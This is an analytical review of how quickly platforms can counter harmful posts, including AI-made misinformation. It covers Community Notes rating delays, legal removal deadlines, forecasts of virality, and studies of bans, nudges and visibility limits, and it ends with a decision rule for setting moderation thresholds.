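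People still have to rate the note, and AI authorship has not made that step much faster. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that the median time to a verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human notes. In a field test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) found that successful notes by its AI writer took 7.4 hours, compared with 5.9 hours for human notes. If a post reaches the writer after three hours and rating takes six more, the note appears after nine hours. That would be sooner than the earlier median of 15.3 hours but later than the half-life of about six hours.

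Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, argues that a shortage of ratings is now the main bottleneck. X's formula effectively requires a minimum number of ratings as well as good ones, and many notes never get enough. Among 152,749 older notes with good but too few ratings, 44.3% received no further ratings from established raters after the first day. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are stronger than those of several notes that X has already published. The main benefit would be that more posts are corrected. In a replay of past data, this rule published an extra 35,945 notes, but it published the notes that X's system also published a median of only 0.9 hours sooner.

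*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a feature from February 2026 in which X's chatbot Grok drafts a note and contributors suggest improvements. This could produce better notes, but each round of suggestions takes time.

### When the legal clock starts

Legal deadlines range from a few hours to no fixed time. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to act "expeditiously" but sets no number of hours, as Truong and colleagues point out, although Schneider and Rizoiu treated 24 hours as the limit. Earlier laws in Germany and Austria gave platforms 24 hours to act on obviously illegal content and seven days for other illegal content. France passed a similar law, but its Constitutional Council struck it down because of the risk to free expression.

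The US Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid request. India's 2026 rules allow three hours after a court or government order and two hours after a complaint about an intimate image. Each deadline runs from the request, complaint or order, not from the time of posting.

The formula for the climate tweets shows how much that matters. The table assumes that the platform uses all the time it has.

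| Time allowed after notice | Harm prevented if notice comes at once | Harm prevented if notice comes after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 43% | 29% |
| 3 hours | 41% | 28% |
| 24 hours | 29% | 26% |
| 48 hours | 26% | 24% |

If notice comes at once, a two-hour deadline prevents 17 percentage points more harm than a 48-hour one. If it comes a day later, the difference is about five points. These percentages don't apply to intimate images, which can do serious harm with a single viewer, but the person pictured still has to discover the image before asking for its removal.

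Platforms already act fairly quickly once they are notified. Truong and colleagues cite company reports for 2024 in which the median time from notice to action was below 24 hours. They conclude that much of the long delay in the EU database occurs before anyone detects or reports the content. In the Delhi case, too, the videos had been online for 22 days before the court's order, so shortening the time limit from 36 hours to three would have saved at most 33 hours.

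A deadline can prevent more harm when people report a post early and the platform ignores them. In the Scottish councillor's case, a deadline that started with a user's report could have led to removal months earlier if the two reports came soon after the upload.

Shortening the time before a platform learns of a post depends on better detection. Truong and colleagues recommend that platforms work more closely with trusted flaggers (expert organisations whose reports platforms must prioritise) and send them the most urgent cases. Because haste causes mistakes, they would have platforms immediately remove only obvious violations and reduce the visibility of doubtful posts until someone has reviewed them. They also want the EU database to record when a platform first detected a post or received notice of it. Researchers could then tell whether a month's delay occurred because the platform was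 slow to act or because nobody had noticed the post.

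## Whether reach can be predicted early enough to guide monitoring

Most posts reach almost nobody. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, found that fewer than 3% of the cascades they studied on Twitter had ten or more retweeters. A provider that could identify, at generation, the few items that will spread could reserve its strictest checks for them. Otherwise, it has to treat all outputs of a given kind alike, whatever audience they later find. A platform can instead publish a post, track its reach, and review it closely only if it starts to spread widely, though some people will see harmful posts in the meantime.

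A forecast of reach is useful only for harms that grow with reach. It also matters more for human reviewers, whose time is scarce, than for automated checks, which are now cheap enough to run on everything.

Prediction before posting uses only the content, the author and the author's past record. Prediction from early spread also uses data from the post's first minutes or first reshares. *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2021) calls this "peeking". It relies on the tendency of posts that do well early to keep doing well, whatever the reason for their early success.

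### What content and author reveal before posting

Martin and colleagues tried to predict how many retweets each of 852 million tweets would get. The tweets dated from February 2015, came from about 51 million users and linked to 100 popular English-language sites. The researchers trained their models on the first three weeks of tweets and tested them on the last week. They scored the forecasts by *R²*, the share of the variation in retweet counts that a forecast explains. A perfect forecast scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0.

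| Information used | R² |
|---|---|
| The link's site and subject, and the time of the tweet | Close to 0 |
| The same, plus how earlier tweets of the same link had done | Below 0.05 |
| Basic facts about the author, such as follower count | Close to 0.2 |
| Author facts plus average retweets of the author's last 200 tweets | 0.42 |
| Best result on the 183 million tweets with complete data | 0.48 |

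Even the past record of identical content improved predictions very little. The author's past success alone predicted reach almost as well as all the information combined.

A company that runs only the generator has the content but usually doesn't know which account will post it, so it is limited to the kind of information that gave an *R²* below 0.05. A company that also runs the platform can use data about the account. When someone tagged Grok on X, for instance, X could look up that account's followers and past posts. It could have applied stricter checks to accounts whose posts usually spread widely.

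The content measures in that study were crude, and newer models analyze text much better. Savatteri, Vidal-Gorène and Cafiero (2025, revised 2026), in *From Veracity to Diffusion*, tested such models on news articles, about one in 20 of which counted as viral. A classifier that used only the text reached an *AUC* of 0.828, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen viral article above a randomly chosen ordinary one about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But at the standard cut-off, it identified only 0.3% of the viral articles.

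A lower cut-off would find more viral articles but raise more false alarms. If the scores of viral and ordinary articles followed bell curves of equal width, catching 80% of the viral ones would mean flagging about a third of all articles. A provider could then skip its strictest check on the other two-thirds, but these would include a fifth of the viral articles. The best model in the study also used the average engagement of each article's source. It found 22.9% of the viral articles, and 52.5% of the articles it flagged were viral.

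Some tools described as estimating viral risk from text were not trained or tested on how far texts spread. Spitale and Germani (2026), in *FakeSpotter*, had a language model score texts on 19 features, such as emotional language and internal contradictions, and combined most of these scores into a risk index from 0 to 100. The highest band means "very likely misinformation with high viral spread potential", but they trained and tested the index on texts labelled true or false. It classified about 79% of 153 test texts correctly, and wrongly flagged 21% of the true short texts and 23% of the true long ones. The index may help to find misleading text, but these results don't show that it can predict reach.

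### How much of the rest is luck

Better data might improve these forecasts, or the remaining variation might be impossible to predict. To separate the two, Martin and colleagues divide success into skill and luck. *Skill* covers every stable quality of a post and its author that affects success, so a lie that appeals to many people has skill in this sense. *Luck* is the randomness that remains. If *s* is a post's success, *q* its skill and *ε* its luck, then

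*s = f(q) + ε*

The share of variation due to luck is

*F = (average variance among posts of equal skill) / (variance among all posts) = 1 − R²*

where *R²* is the score of an ideal forecast that knows each post's skill exactly. If equally skilled posts always did equally well, *F* would be 0. The best real forecast left 52% of the variation unexplained, but some of that may be skill that the available data failed to capture.

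To find the upper limit on prediction accuracy, the researchers simulated a network of 7 million accounts in which each person who shares a post passes it to each neighbour with a fixed probability. A post's infectiousness, *R₀*, is the average number of new sharers that each sharer produces. They ran 8 billion cascades, 1,000 for each combination of starting account and infectiousness.

When every post was equally infectious, at a level that matched real cascade sizes, a forecaster with perfect knowledge reached an *R²* of 0.93. When infectiousness (*R₀*) averaged 0.2 and varied by just 15% between posts, the best possible *R²* fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew each post's exact value. This is probably because variation produces some highly infectious posts, whose cascades are larger and differ more from one run to the next. Errors in estimating infectiousness reduce *R²*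 further. With *R₀* at 0.3 for every post, *R²* fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the typical error rose from 20% to 30% of the true value.

The simulation leaves out much of real social media, including close-knit groups and recommendation algorithms, so 0.60 isn't a measured limit for any platform. *R²* is also a harsh test, because a few huge cascades can dominate it and a monitor needs only a sensible order of priority. An earlier Twitter study that Martin and colleagues cite explained only about a third of the variation between individual cascades, yet its predictions matched average cascade sizes almost perfectly. A platform can therefore identify quite well which accounts' posts tend to spread, even if it can't tell which of those posts will spread.

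### What the first reshares add

Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014), in *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, asked a question that a platform could ask repeatedly as a post spreads: if a cascade has *k* reshares, will it reach 2*k*? They chose doubling because it makes the test fair. Cascade sizes roughly follow a power law, in which large cascades become rarer at a steady rate. If the exponent of the power law is *α*, the median final size of cascades that reach *k* is

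*median = k × 2^(1/(α − 1))*

When *α* is close to 2, as on Facebook, cascades that reach size *k* have a median final size of about 2*k*. About half of them therefore double, so guessing whether one will double is right about 50% of the time.

The researchers used 150,572 public photos posted on Facebook in June 2013, each with at least five reshares. After observing the first five reshares, they correctly predicted whether a photo would reach ten in 79.5% of cases. Accuracy was 78.0% with measures of speed alone, 72.2% with everything except speed, and only 55.8% with just the photo and its caption.

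Accuracy rose with *k*, the number of reshares already observed. It was easier to predict whether a photo with 25 reshares would get 25 more than whether one with five would get five more. Among photos that eventually got at least 100 reshares, accuracy kept rising linearly as the researchers observed more of the first 100.

Prediction might work less well for an anonymous fake than it did in this test. Pages, the accounts of companies, celebrities and other public entities, started 81% of the cascades. Accuracy was above 80% for those but slightly under 70% for cascades that ordinary users started. The test also left out every photo with fewer than five reshares, so it didn't measure whether one can predict which new posts will reach five.

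Cheng and colleagues then compared copies of the same photo uploaded by different people, using 983 groups of identical photos with 38,073 cascades in total. Typically one or a few copies spread widely and the rest hardly spread. The average Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all copies spread equally and approaches 1 when one copy accounts for all the spread, was 0.787. Since the photos were identical, the differences must have come from who posted them, when, and who happened to see them first. In groups of at least ten, the largest cascade was twice as likely to come from the first fifth of uploads as from the last fifth.

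Yet early spread still helped to predict which copy of a photo would spread furthest. Given ten copies, the researchers' model picked the right one 49.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A generator produces the file before any copies have spread, so even a perfect judgement of the image's appeal would not tell the provider which copy will spread.

### Recent tests on memes, claims and false stories

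In *Early Multimodal Prediction of Cross-Lingual Meme Virality on Reddit*, Dogan, Dethlefs and Chakraborty (2025) show that several hours of watching can make predictions of virality much more accurate. They tracked 46,578 memes from 25 Reddit communities between March and May 2025 and trained a model to identify the roughly 5% that went viral. They tested it on 9,316 memes from the last two weeks of that period, using *PR AUC*, which roughly averages precision over all levels of recall. Guessing would score about 0.05. The model scored 0.43 after 30 minutes and 0.80 after seven hours.

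Models that used only the content scored low throughout. In the first half hour, the best predictors were the author's record and the community. Later, how quickly a meme gathered votes and comments mattered more. The data excluded posts that moderators had removed, so the test doesn't show how well the method works on material that a monitor would want to catch.

In *Forecasting the Growth of Social Media Information Cascades* (October 2026), Gupta, Gorle and colleagues used the first 30 minutes of activity to forecast the growth of cascades from claims that might need fact-checking. They trained on 1,422 cascades and tested on 352 others, which came from 59 separate claims. A simple count of early tweets and retweets gave an *R²* of 0.307 for later growth, measured on a logarithmic scale.

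They then added two measures of how the early activity was distributed. One used the depth of the cascade, meaning how many steps each retweet was from the original:

*depth entropy = −Σ p(d) × log₂ p(d)*

where *p(d)* is the share of tweets at depth *d*. If seven people all retweet the original directly, the score is 0.54. If three retweet it directly, two retweet them and two more retweet those, the score is 1.9. The other measure did the same for arrival times. Together they raised *R²* only slightly, to 0.323.

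The gain looked larger among the 97 test cascades that already had at least 15 tweets after half an hour, where *R²* rose from 0.248 to 0.395. But the 95% confidence interval for that gain runs from −0.03 to 0.31, so the extra measures may not have helped. The interval for the full test set also includes zero. These *R²* values aren't comparable with those for the 852 million tweets, because Gupta and colleagues predicted only future growth, on a different scale, and without using the tweet author's record.

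Early signals may be less reliable for false stories. Savatteri and colleagues used the likes on a news story's first tweets to predict whether it would end up among the top 5% of its kind. For true stories, AUC rose from 0.685 with one tweet to 0.907 with ten. For false stories, it fell from 0.661 to 0.537, barely better than guessing. Early likes were still somewhat useful for predicting whether a false story would end up in the top half, with AUC rising from 0.574 to 0.665.

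The drop for the most popular false stories may partly be noise, since only one story in 20 was in the top group. True and false stories also differed in scale, with 59,315 likes needed to enter the top 5% of true stories and only 2,828 for false ones. The test also seems to count all the likes the first tweets eventually received, including those that came too late to use in a real forecast. Even so, the drop gives platforms a reason to test their forecasts on harmful posts before relying on them, because good results on ordinary news may not carry over.

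### Whether AI-made content spreads differently

Most of this evidence comes from posts written by people. The closest comparison for false content is *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025), which covers 82,076 misleading posts on X from January 2023 to January 2025. All had Community Notes that raters found helpful, and 6,024 were described in their notes as containing AI-made content. After adjusting for differences in subject, media type and account, the posts with AI-made content got 15.9% more reposts, 19.3% more likes and 12.3% more views than the others.

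They did so from smaller accounts, averaging about 596,000 followers compared with 882,000. A forecast that relied heavily on follower counts would therefore tend to underestimate their reach. The sample leaves out convincing fakes that nobody recognised, and these might spread differently. A language model also rated the AI-made posts in the sample as less believable on average than the other misleading posts.

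On LinkedIn, AI-assisted posts get more engagement mostly because they are longer and contain fewer links. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, scored 995,629 posts from 0 to 1 for how much AI appeared to have contributed. They then compared posts by the same author, using 559,149 posts from 106,968 people. Each increase of 0.1 in the score was associated with 1.5% more reactions and comments. Greater length accounted for about 60% of the association, and fewer links for another 34%. The data had no share counts, and authors may use AI more on posts they want to succeed. By contrast, *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) found that on the blogging site Medium, articles that a detector judged to be human-written got slightly more likes and comments.

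A study of images on Reddit found a more dramatic but less reliable result. In *When GenAI Meets Fake News*, Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil (2025) grouped 5,660 posts into 1,804 cascades and used automated classifiers to label AI-made images and misinformation. Cascades with both averaged 27 posts, compared with five for AI images alone and fewer than three for misinformation alone. But individual posts with only AI images drew far less engagement than posts with only misinformation. The misinformation classifier agreed with human reviewers on only about 80% of a sample of titles.

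The study also reports an AUC of 0.998 for predicting which cascades become large. The model used features averaged over every post in the cascade, including later ones, so this isn't an early forecast.

The differences on X and LinkedIn are small compared with the differences between copies of a single photo on Facebook, so the account and the early spread will probably also be the best guides to the reach of AI-made posts. How fast AI-made posts spread is less certain, because none of these comparisons measured the first minutes or hours. A platform shouldn't assume that an AI video has the same half-life as a human-written tweet.

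AI may matter more because it lets people make many attempts. If each post has a 2% chance of spreading widely, someone who posts 100 versions has an 87% chance that at least one will, provided their chances are independent. The person posting doesn't need to know in advance which version will spread, but a monitor does if it wants to check only some of them. For a crude campaign, 87% is probably too high, because versions from the same obscure account may all fail together.

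Accounts that share many AI images may be easier to identify than posts that will spread widely. *Synthetic Politics* (2025), which examined election posts on X, found that about 12% of images were AI-made and that 10% of the people sharing such images accounted for 80% of them. A platform could watch those accounts closely without predicting each image's reach, although a campaign can spread its posts over many new accounts.

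### When to stop watching

Each minute of watching improves the forecast and leaves less harm to prevent. Suppose a platform has enough reviewers to examine 100 posts and wants to use them on posts that will go viral. Waiting pays if

*precision later / precision now > preventable share now / preventable share later*

As a rough example, we can combine the Reddit forecasts with the climate tweets from Schneider and Rizoiu's model. We treat the PR AUC scores as if they were precision, and assume that every viral post the reviewers find is harmful and that they remove it at once.

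| | After 30 minutes | After 7 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Viral posts among the 100 reviewed | 43 | 80 |
| Harm prevented per viral post, if the platform also removes the posts it inspires | 52% | 36% |
| Total prevented, in viral posts' worth of harm | 22 | 29 |
| Harm prevented per viral post, if the platform removes only the original | 27% | 14% |
| Total prevented, in viral posts' worth of harm | 12 | 11 |

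If the platform can also remove the posts that a harmful post inspires, waiting seven hours prevents more harm, because precision grows by a factor of 1.86 while the preventable share shrinks by a factor of only 1.45. If it can remove only the original, waiting makes little difference. These figures come from different platforms and different kinds of post, so they illustrate the calculation rather than support a particular waiting time. On a network where posts spread more slowly, waiting would reduce the preventable share by less.

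A platform can also time its reviews by counting reshares or replies instead of minutes. Gupta and colleagues examined 563 discussions of breaking-news rumours that drew at least 15 replies. The fifteenth reply came after a median of 28.8 minutes, but it came within 12.9 minutes in the fastest quarter of discussions and after more than 73 minutes in the slowest. A review at 30 minutes would reach the fastest quarter at least 17 minutes after their fifteenth reply. A review triggered by the fifteenth reply would reach them sooner and skip posts that never drew 15 replies.

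An account's record is available at upload, so a platform can use it to decide when to check a post. It could check immediately if the account's posts usually spread widely, and wait for five reshares if the account has no such record. The check at five reshares matters particularly for AI-made fakes, which on X came more often from smaller accounts.

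## What network interventions achieve without judging every post

A platform that can't tell which posts will spread can still slow sharing in general, or act on the accounts that share the most. One decision then covers many posts. For example, if a platform ranks an unreliable website lower, every link to that site becomes less visible. Someone still has to choose the accounts, websites or topics, but there are far fewer of these than posts.

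### Immunising accounts and starting a competing cascade

The theory borrows from the control of infectious disease. An account that won't pass on a false story is like a vaccinated person, because the story stops there. Suppose each harmful post leads to *n∗* others on average, as in Schneider and Rizoiu's model, and a share *x* of users, chosen at random, stop passing such posts on. The total number of harmful posts then falls by

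*reduction = n∗x / (1 − n∗ + n∗x)*

With *n∗* = 0.75, immunising 10% of users cuts the total by 23%, because each prevented post would have led to others. Targeting the accounts that cause the most spread can cut the total much further. If 1% of accounts caused half of the onward spread, silencing them would halve *n∗* and cut the total by 60%, provided nobody took their place.

The other approach is to spread a true story that reaches people before the false one does. It is hard to choose which accounts should start it. A paper listed in the US National Science Foundation's public repository considers networks where any number of campaigns compete. It proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal choice on every network, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. Some methods may still work well in practice, and the paper reports encouraging experiments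 with several.

*It's the Algorithm* describes a field experiment in which the search engine DuckDuckGo added a row of news stories to search results that included Russian state-affiliated media with a record of false claims. Clicks on news rose by 40%, but clicks on the state-affiliated sites did not fall significantly. Search results don't spread from person to person, so the experiment tested only whether good information draws attention away from bad.

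### A model of election rumours

Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, modelled how misleading stories about the 2020 US election spread on Twitter. They identified 430 stories, used search terms to collect tweets about each, and picked out periods when discussion grew and then faded. Their final data covered 454 of these periods and 10.5 million posts.

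The model moves forward in five-minute steps and tracks each story's *virality*, *v*, a measure of how visible it is:

*v now = decay × v one step earlier + log(total followers of accounts that posted in that step)*

*expected posts in the next step = e^(α + βv)*

The decay reflects competing topics and people who have already seen the story. The researchers estimated the decay, *α* and *β* separately for each event, then simulated the events with different interventions.

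| Intervention | Fewer posts if the platform acts on every event | Rough figure if it acts on a fifth of events |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the whole topic after 30 minutes | 93.8% | 19% |
| Remove the whole topic after four hours | 55.6% | 11% |
| Reduce virality by 10% after four hours | 45.3% | 9% |

The last column divides the first by five, which assumes the chosen events are typical in size. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found a large drop when they simulated action on 20% of events.

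Removing a topic after 30 minutes prevents much more than removing individual posts at the same age, which prevented 52% in the climate-tweet model. In that model, each new post still gets 30 minutes online, whereas removing a topic stops all discussion of it at once. But removing a topic also silences people who dispute the false story. A search for "sharpiegate", a false claim that marker pens had invalidated ballots, would find both believers and critics.

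A *virality circuit breaker* slows a topic without deleting anything, for instance by no longer recommending posts about it. In the model, a 10% reduction in virality after four hours achieved about four-fifths as much as removing the topic. Virality appears in an exponent, so reducing it by 10% is not the same as reducing views by 10%. If *βv* is 5, for example, the reduction cuts expected posts in the next five minutes by 39%. The study does not establish how much a platform would have to change its recommendations to reduce virality by 10%.

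Nudges are small prompts, such as a reminder to think about accuracy before sharing. Since they apply to everyone, they resemble random immunisation, and the simple formula gives results close to the model's:

| Reduction in each user's sharing | Fewer posts, simple formula with *n∗* = 0.75 | Fewer posts, Bak-Coleman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 15.2% |
| 10% | 23% | 26.4% |
| 20% | 38% | 40.3% |
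| 40% | 55% | 55.6% |

The match is partly luck, because the value of *n∗* comes from tweets about climate change. But in both calculations, a small change in each person's behaviour compounds as the story spreads. Bak-Coleman and colleagues doubt that nudges can reduce sharing by much more than 20%.

A modest combination of measures cut posts by 53.3%. It slowed 5% of events after two hours, removed a fifth of those after four hours, used a nudge to reduce everyone's sharing by 10%, and banned some accounts. If the slowed events were typical, stopping them completely would have prevented only about 5% of posts, so most of the benefit must have come from the nudge and the bans. A stronger combination cut posts by 63.0%.

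### Banning the accounts that spread the most

The bans covered 1,504 accounts that had disappeared from Twitter by late January 2021. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that removing them cut posts by 30%, but their 89% credible interval, which should contain the true value with 89% probability, runs from 10.2% to 22.7%. The estimate should lie inside that range, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong. Both appear in the copy on the US National Library of Medicine's website. If the interval is right, the bans did about as much as a 5% nudge and less than the 10% nudge the study compares them to.

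The combination also included a three-strikes rule, which banned accounts after they took part in three separate misleading stories. Retweets counted as strikes, because large accounts could otherwise avoid bans by retweeting small, disposable ones. Applying the rule only to verified accounts cut posts by 12.7%. Applying it only to accounts above a certain number of followers had a pronounced effect only when that number was as low as about 10,000. Bak-Coleman and colleagues conclude that effective bans would have to remove tens of thousands of users.

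A much shorter list might be enough for some subjects. Verdolotti, Luceri and Giordano (2025), in *Predicting, Evaluating, and Explaining Top Misinformation Spreaders via Archetypal User Behavior*, ranked accounts by how much they had spread links to news sites with very low credibility ratings. The ratings apply to whole sites, so nobody had to judge individual tweets.

One of their rankings adapts the *h-index*, a measure of scientists' influence. An account has an h-index of 5 if five of its posts have at least five reshares each, but it doesn't have six posts with at least six. The index therefore rewards repeated success more than a single hit. To give recent activity more weight, the researchers updated each account's score every two weeks:

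*new score = 0.5 × previous score + 0.5 × h-index for the latest two weeks*

An account with a score of 4 and a new h-index of 10 would move up to 7.

The researchers then checked the ranking against later Italian tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. The top three accounts were the author or resharer in 33.3% of reshares of low-credibility links, and the top ten in 45.8%. The top ten accounts by the ordinary h-index, which lacks the two-week updates, were involved in 40.4%. A machine-learning model that also used how often accounts reshared such links, and whether they acted together, matched the updated ranking's result for the top ten.

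Ten accounts mattered so much partly because the Italian conversation was small, with about 52,000 users compared with 10.8 million accounts in the election data. Verdolotti and colleagues also only subtracted the banned accounts' reshares from the total, whereas in Bak-Coleman and colleagues' model, the remaining accounts can keep spreading a story.

### Lockouts, hidden posts and sharing limits

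*Conspiracy Theory Rabbit Holes Emerge via Interacting Contagions* (Tschofenig, Vicinanza and colleagues, July 2026) adds to its simulation the possibility that believing one false story makes people more open to the next. The researchers also followed 7,416 Twitter users, found through hashtags such as #coronahoax, and recorded when each first endorsed any of 15 conspiracy theories. Immediately after a first endorsement, the rate of endorsing another was nearly 20 times the rate of first endorsements. Some of that increase may reflect people who were always more inclined to endorse such theories.

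| Intervention in the simulation | Reduction in spread |
|---|---|
| Stop users from posting for four hours after an endorsement | About 8% |
| Stop users from posting for a week after an endorsement | About 69% |
| Hide 95% of conspiracy posts from other users | About 82% |
| Warn users before a first endorsement, and half give up | About 73% |

The researchers measured spread as the area under the curve of how many users had endorsed each theory over time. Delaying an endorsement therefore counts as a partial success, so these percentages are hard to compare with reductions in posts.

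Short lockouts achieved little because the raised risk lasted about 17 days after a first endorsement. Hiding posts worked well only when a large share of them were hidden, since the remaining posts could keep a theory circulating. A successful warning prevented the endorsement, so it protected both the user and the people who would have seen the post.

All three interventions require judging posts. A platform has to recognise nearly all conspiracy posts to hide 95% of them, and it has to recognise an endorsement before it can lock out or warn the user. The warning result is also optimistic, because half of users give up, which is far more than Bak-Coleman and colleagues consider plausible for a nudge, and in the simulation users who give up never endorse that theory later.

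General limits on sharing don't require judging posts. WhatsApp, for example, lets users forward a message to at most five contacts at once. *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues, 2023) simulated obstacles that make sharing harder. These reduced the number of posts but did not improve their average quality, because they stopped good and bad posts alike. Quality rose only when the obstacle also taught users to recognise better posts, for instance through a short quiz. Blocking 10% of reshares was then enough to raise quality, and blocking more brought no further improvement. The paper also cites a model in which limits on forwarding raised the ratio of true to false messages, but that model assumes that messages change each time someone passes them on.

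### What happened when platforms acted

None of these simulations lets users look for content that has disappeared. Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues (2023), in *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, found signs that Facebook users did. In December 2020, Facebook announced that it would remove false claims about COVID-19 vaccines and accounts that repeatedly posted them. It extended the policy to other vaccines in February 2021.

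The researchers followed 216 pages and 100 groups that mainly discussed vaccines. They used posts from the year ending in mid-November 2020 to project activity without the policies, then compared the projections with actual activity up to February 2022.

| | Posts compared with projection | Engagement compared with projection |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-vaccine pages | 51% lower | No clear change (between 72% lower and 90% higher) |
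| Anti-vaccine groups | 68% lower | 33% higher (between 5% and 69% higher) |
| Pro-vaccine pages | 28% lower | 22% lower |
| Pro-vaccine groups | No clear change | No clear change |

Facebook removed 37 of the 114 anti-vaccine pages, but also 12 of the 102 pro-vaccine pages. The range for total engagement with anti-vaccine pages, both removed and remaining, is so wide that the policies could have reduced it substantially. The evidence from anti-vaccine groups is stronger, because engagement there rose above the projection, although not significantly more than in pro-vaccine groups. COVID-19 vaccines first became available during this period, so interest might have grown even more without the removals. Comparing the groups with pro-vaccine ones only partly corrects for this.

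Broniatowski and colleagues attribute the result to continuing demand and to Facebook's design, which gave people several routes to the same content. Anti-vaccine pages linked to one another, so followers of one could find others. Groups and pages also posted the same links within seconds of each other, so copies remained when Facebook removed one. Removals broke up some of these networks, but new groups reconnected them.

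The news feed provided another route, because Facebook showed posts to more people if they attracted reactions. In September 2020, the company stopped counting angry reactions when ranking posts. Angry reactions to anti-vaccine posts then fell and other reactions rose, which the researchers interpret as users finding a way around the change. Links to less strictly moderated video and social sites also became about three times as common. The researchers' simulation best matched the Facebook data when removals moved demand to the remaining pages and groups instead of reducing it.

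Twitter had similar trouble. In *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025), Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues found that several clusters of vaccine-sceptical accounts produced a growing share of tweets about vaccines and became more viral despite the company's efforts. Popular Science's *Twitter's efforts to tackle misleading tweets just made them thrive elsewhere* reports that when Twitter restricted some of Donald Trump's tweets, people could still post screenshots of them on other sites.

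Reducing visibility worked much better in the DuckDuckGo experiment. Moving the Russian state-affiliated sites down by about eight places cut the share of searches that led to a click on them from 5.84% to 2.90%. Moving them down by about six places cut it by nearly 30%. Users weren't significantly more likely to leave without clicking anything, so many seem to have accepted another source. Someone who follows an anti-vaccine group may be less willing to do that, so demotion may protect people who come across false content by chance better than those who seek it out.

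Platforms might also deter people from posting. Karami, Kordzadeh and Harn (2026), in *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination*, looked for lasting changes in tweets from 2011 to 2021 that supported false claims about cancer. They estimated that the number of bots spreading such claims fell by 84% after Twitter began a campaign of removals in 2017, by 87% after it began reducing visibility in 2018, and by 72% after it began adding information in 2020. They found no significant change in the number of humans spreading the claims or in how much those humans posted.

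The result for humans is weaker evidence that the removal campaign failed than it sounds. The standard error is so large that the number of people spreading the claims could have halved or risen almost sixfold. The researchers also couldn't classify about a third of the accounts as bots or humans, mostly because Twitter had suspended them or they no longer existed. Removal may have had the most effect on those accounts.

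### When new accounts and new wording cost little

Karami and colleagues' data end before the release of ChatGPT, and they note that researchers disagree about how well current tools detect bots that use language models. So the large fall in bots may not extend to accounts that write fluent, varied posts. Researchers have little direct evidence on how bans or visibility limits affect such accounts, but existing studies suggest which measures would lose the most effectiveness.

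Rankings of top spreaders rely on past behaviour, so they miss new accounts. This was a small problem in the Italian data, where only 2.9% of low-credibility reshares in the test period were between two accounts that hadn't appeared earlier. A platform could track this percentage to see whether bans based on past behaviour were missing more of the spread.

A three-strikes rule is also easier to get around when accounts are cheap. A campaign that promotes 30 false stories with 100 accounts each could normally use the same 100 accounts throughout, but if each account lasts for only three stories, it needs 1,000. X has charged a small fee for new accounts in some regions, but even at a dollar each, 1,000 accounts would cost only $1,000.

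Audiences are harder to replace than accounts. In Bak-Coleman and colleagues' model, virality depends on the combined follower count of everyone who posts, so 1,000 accounts with 100 followers each count as much as one account with 100,000. In practice, they would have the same effect only if the followers were real people and few of them followed more than one of the accounts. Bots that follow each other add to the count without adding human viewers.

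Rewording posts can defeat a search for identical text, but a platform can still notice many accounts sharing the same link within seconds of each other, whatever their captions. A campaign could respond by varying the links too. Limits on a whole topic are harder to evade, although Bak-Coleman and colleagues relied on analysts who kept updating the search terms as new claims appeared. A platform could also restrict how far any new account's posts travel until the account has built up a record. That would slow a campaign without the platform having to detect AI, but it would also hold back every genuine newcomer.

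## What a false alarm costs at each stage

A monitor's score is useful only with a rule for when to act on it. Let *p* be the probability that an item is harmful, *C* the cost of acting on a harmless item, and *R* the preventable harm if the item is harmful (in the earlier formula, *R* stood for reach). Acting has an expected cost of *(1 − p) × C*, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *p × R*. Acting is therefore the better choice when

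*p > C / (C + R)*

If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a harmful item would do 10 units of preventable harm, the threshold for blocking is a 1/11 (about 9%) chance that the item is harmful, so it can be right to block something that is probably harmless.

The rule works only if the monitor's scores are real probabilities, so that about 20% of items scored at 0.2 turn out to be harmful. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) applied the rule to a program that looks for malicious edits. The threshold that worked best on test data was consistently higher than the one the rule gave. When a false alarm was treated as more than 30 times as bad as a miss, the best threshold was so high that the program was useless. *Safety-Flag* points out that rescaling a model's scores can make thresholds meaningful but doesn't make the model better at telling harmful items from harmless ones.

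The base rate also affects which model a company should use. *Safety-Flag* compares models by

*cost = (1 − π) × false alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate*

where *π* is the base rate and *λ* is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. OLMo-2-7B was the best choice when at most 5% of items were harmful, while a high cost for misses favoured models that missed less. A provider that screens all its traffic may therefore need a different model from a platform that screens only posts users have reported, where harmful items are more common.

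### How the threshold changes over time

For harm that grows with reach, *R* shrinks as more people see the post. The table applies the removal figures for the climate tweets to the example above, with the cost of a false alarm fixed at 1.

| When the monitor acts | Preventable harm, *R* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 10 | 9% |
| After 1 hour | 4.7 | 18% |
| After 24 hours | 2.9 | 26% |
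| After 1 week | 2.0 | 33% |

The platform needs more certainty as time passes, but it also has more evidence, such as comments, reports and fact-checks. A post with a 15% probability of harm at upload might have a 2% or 90% probability a day later.

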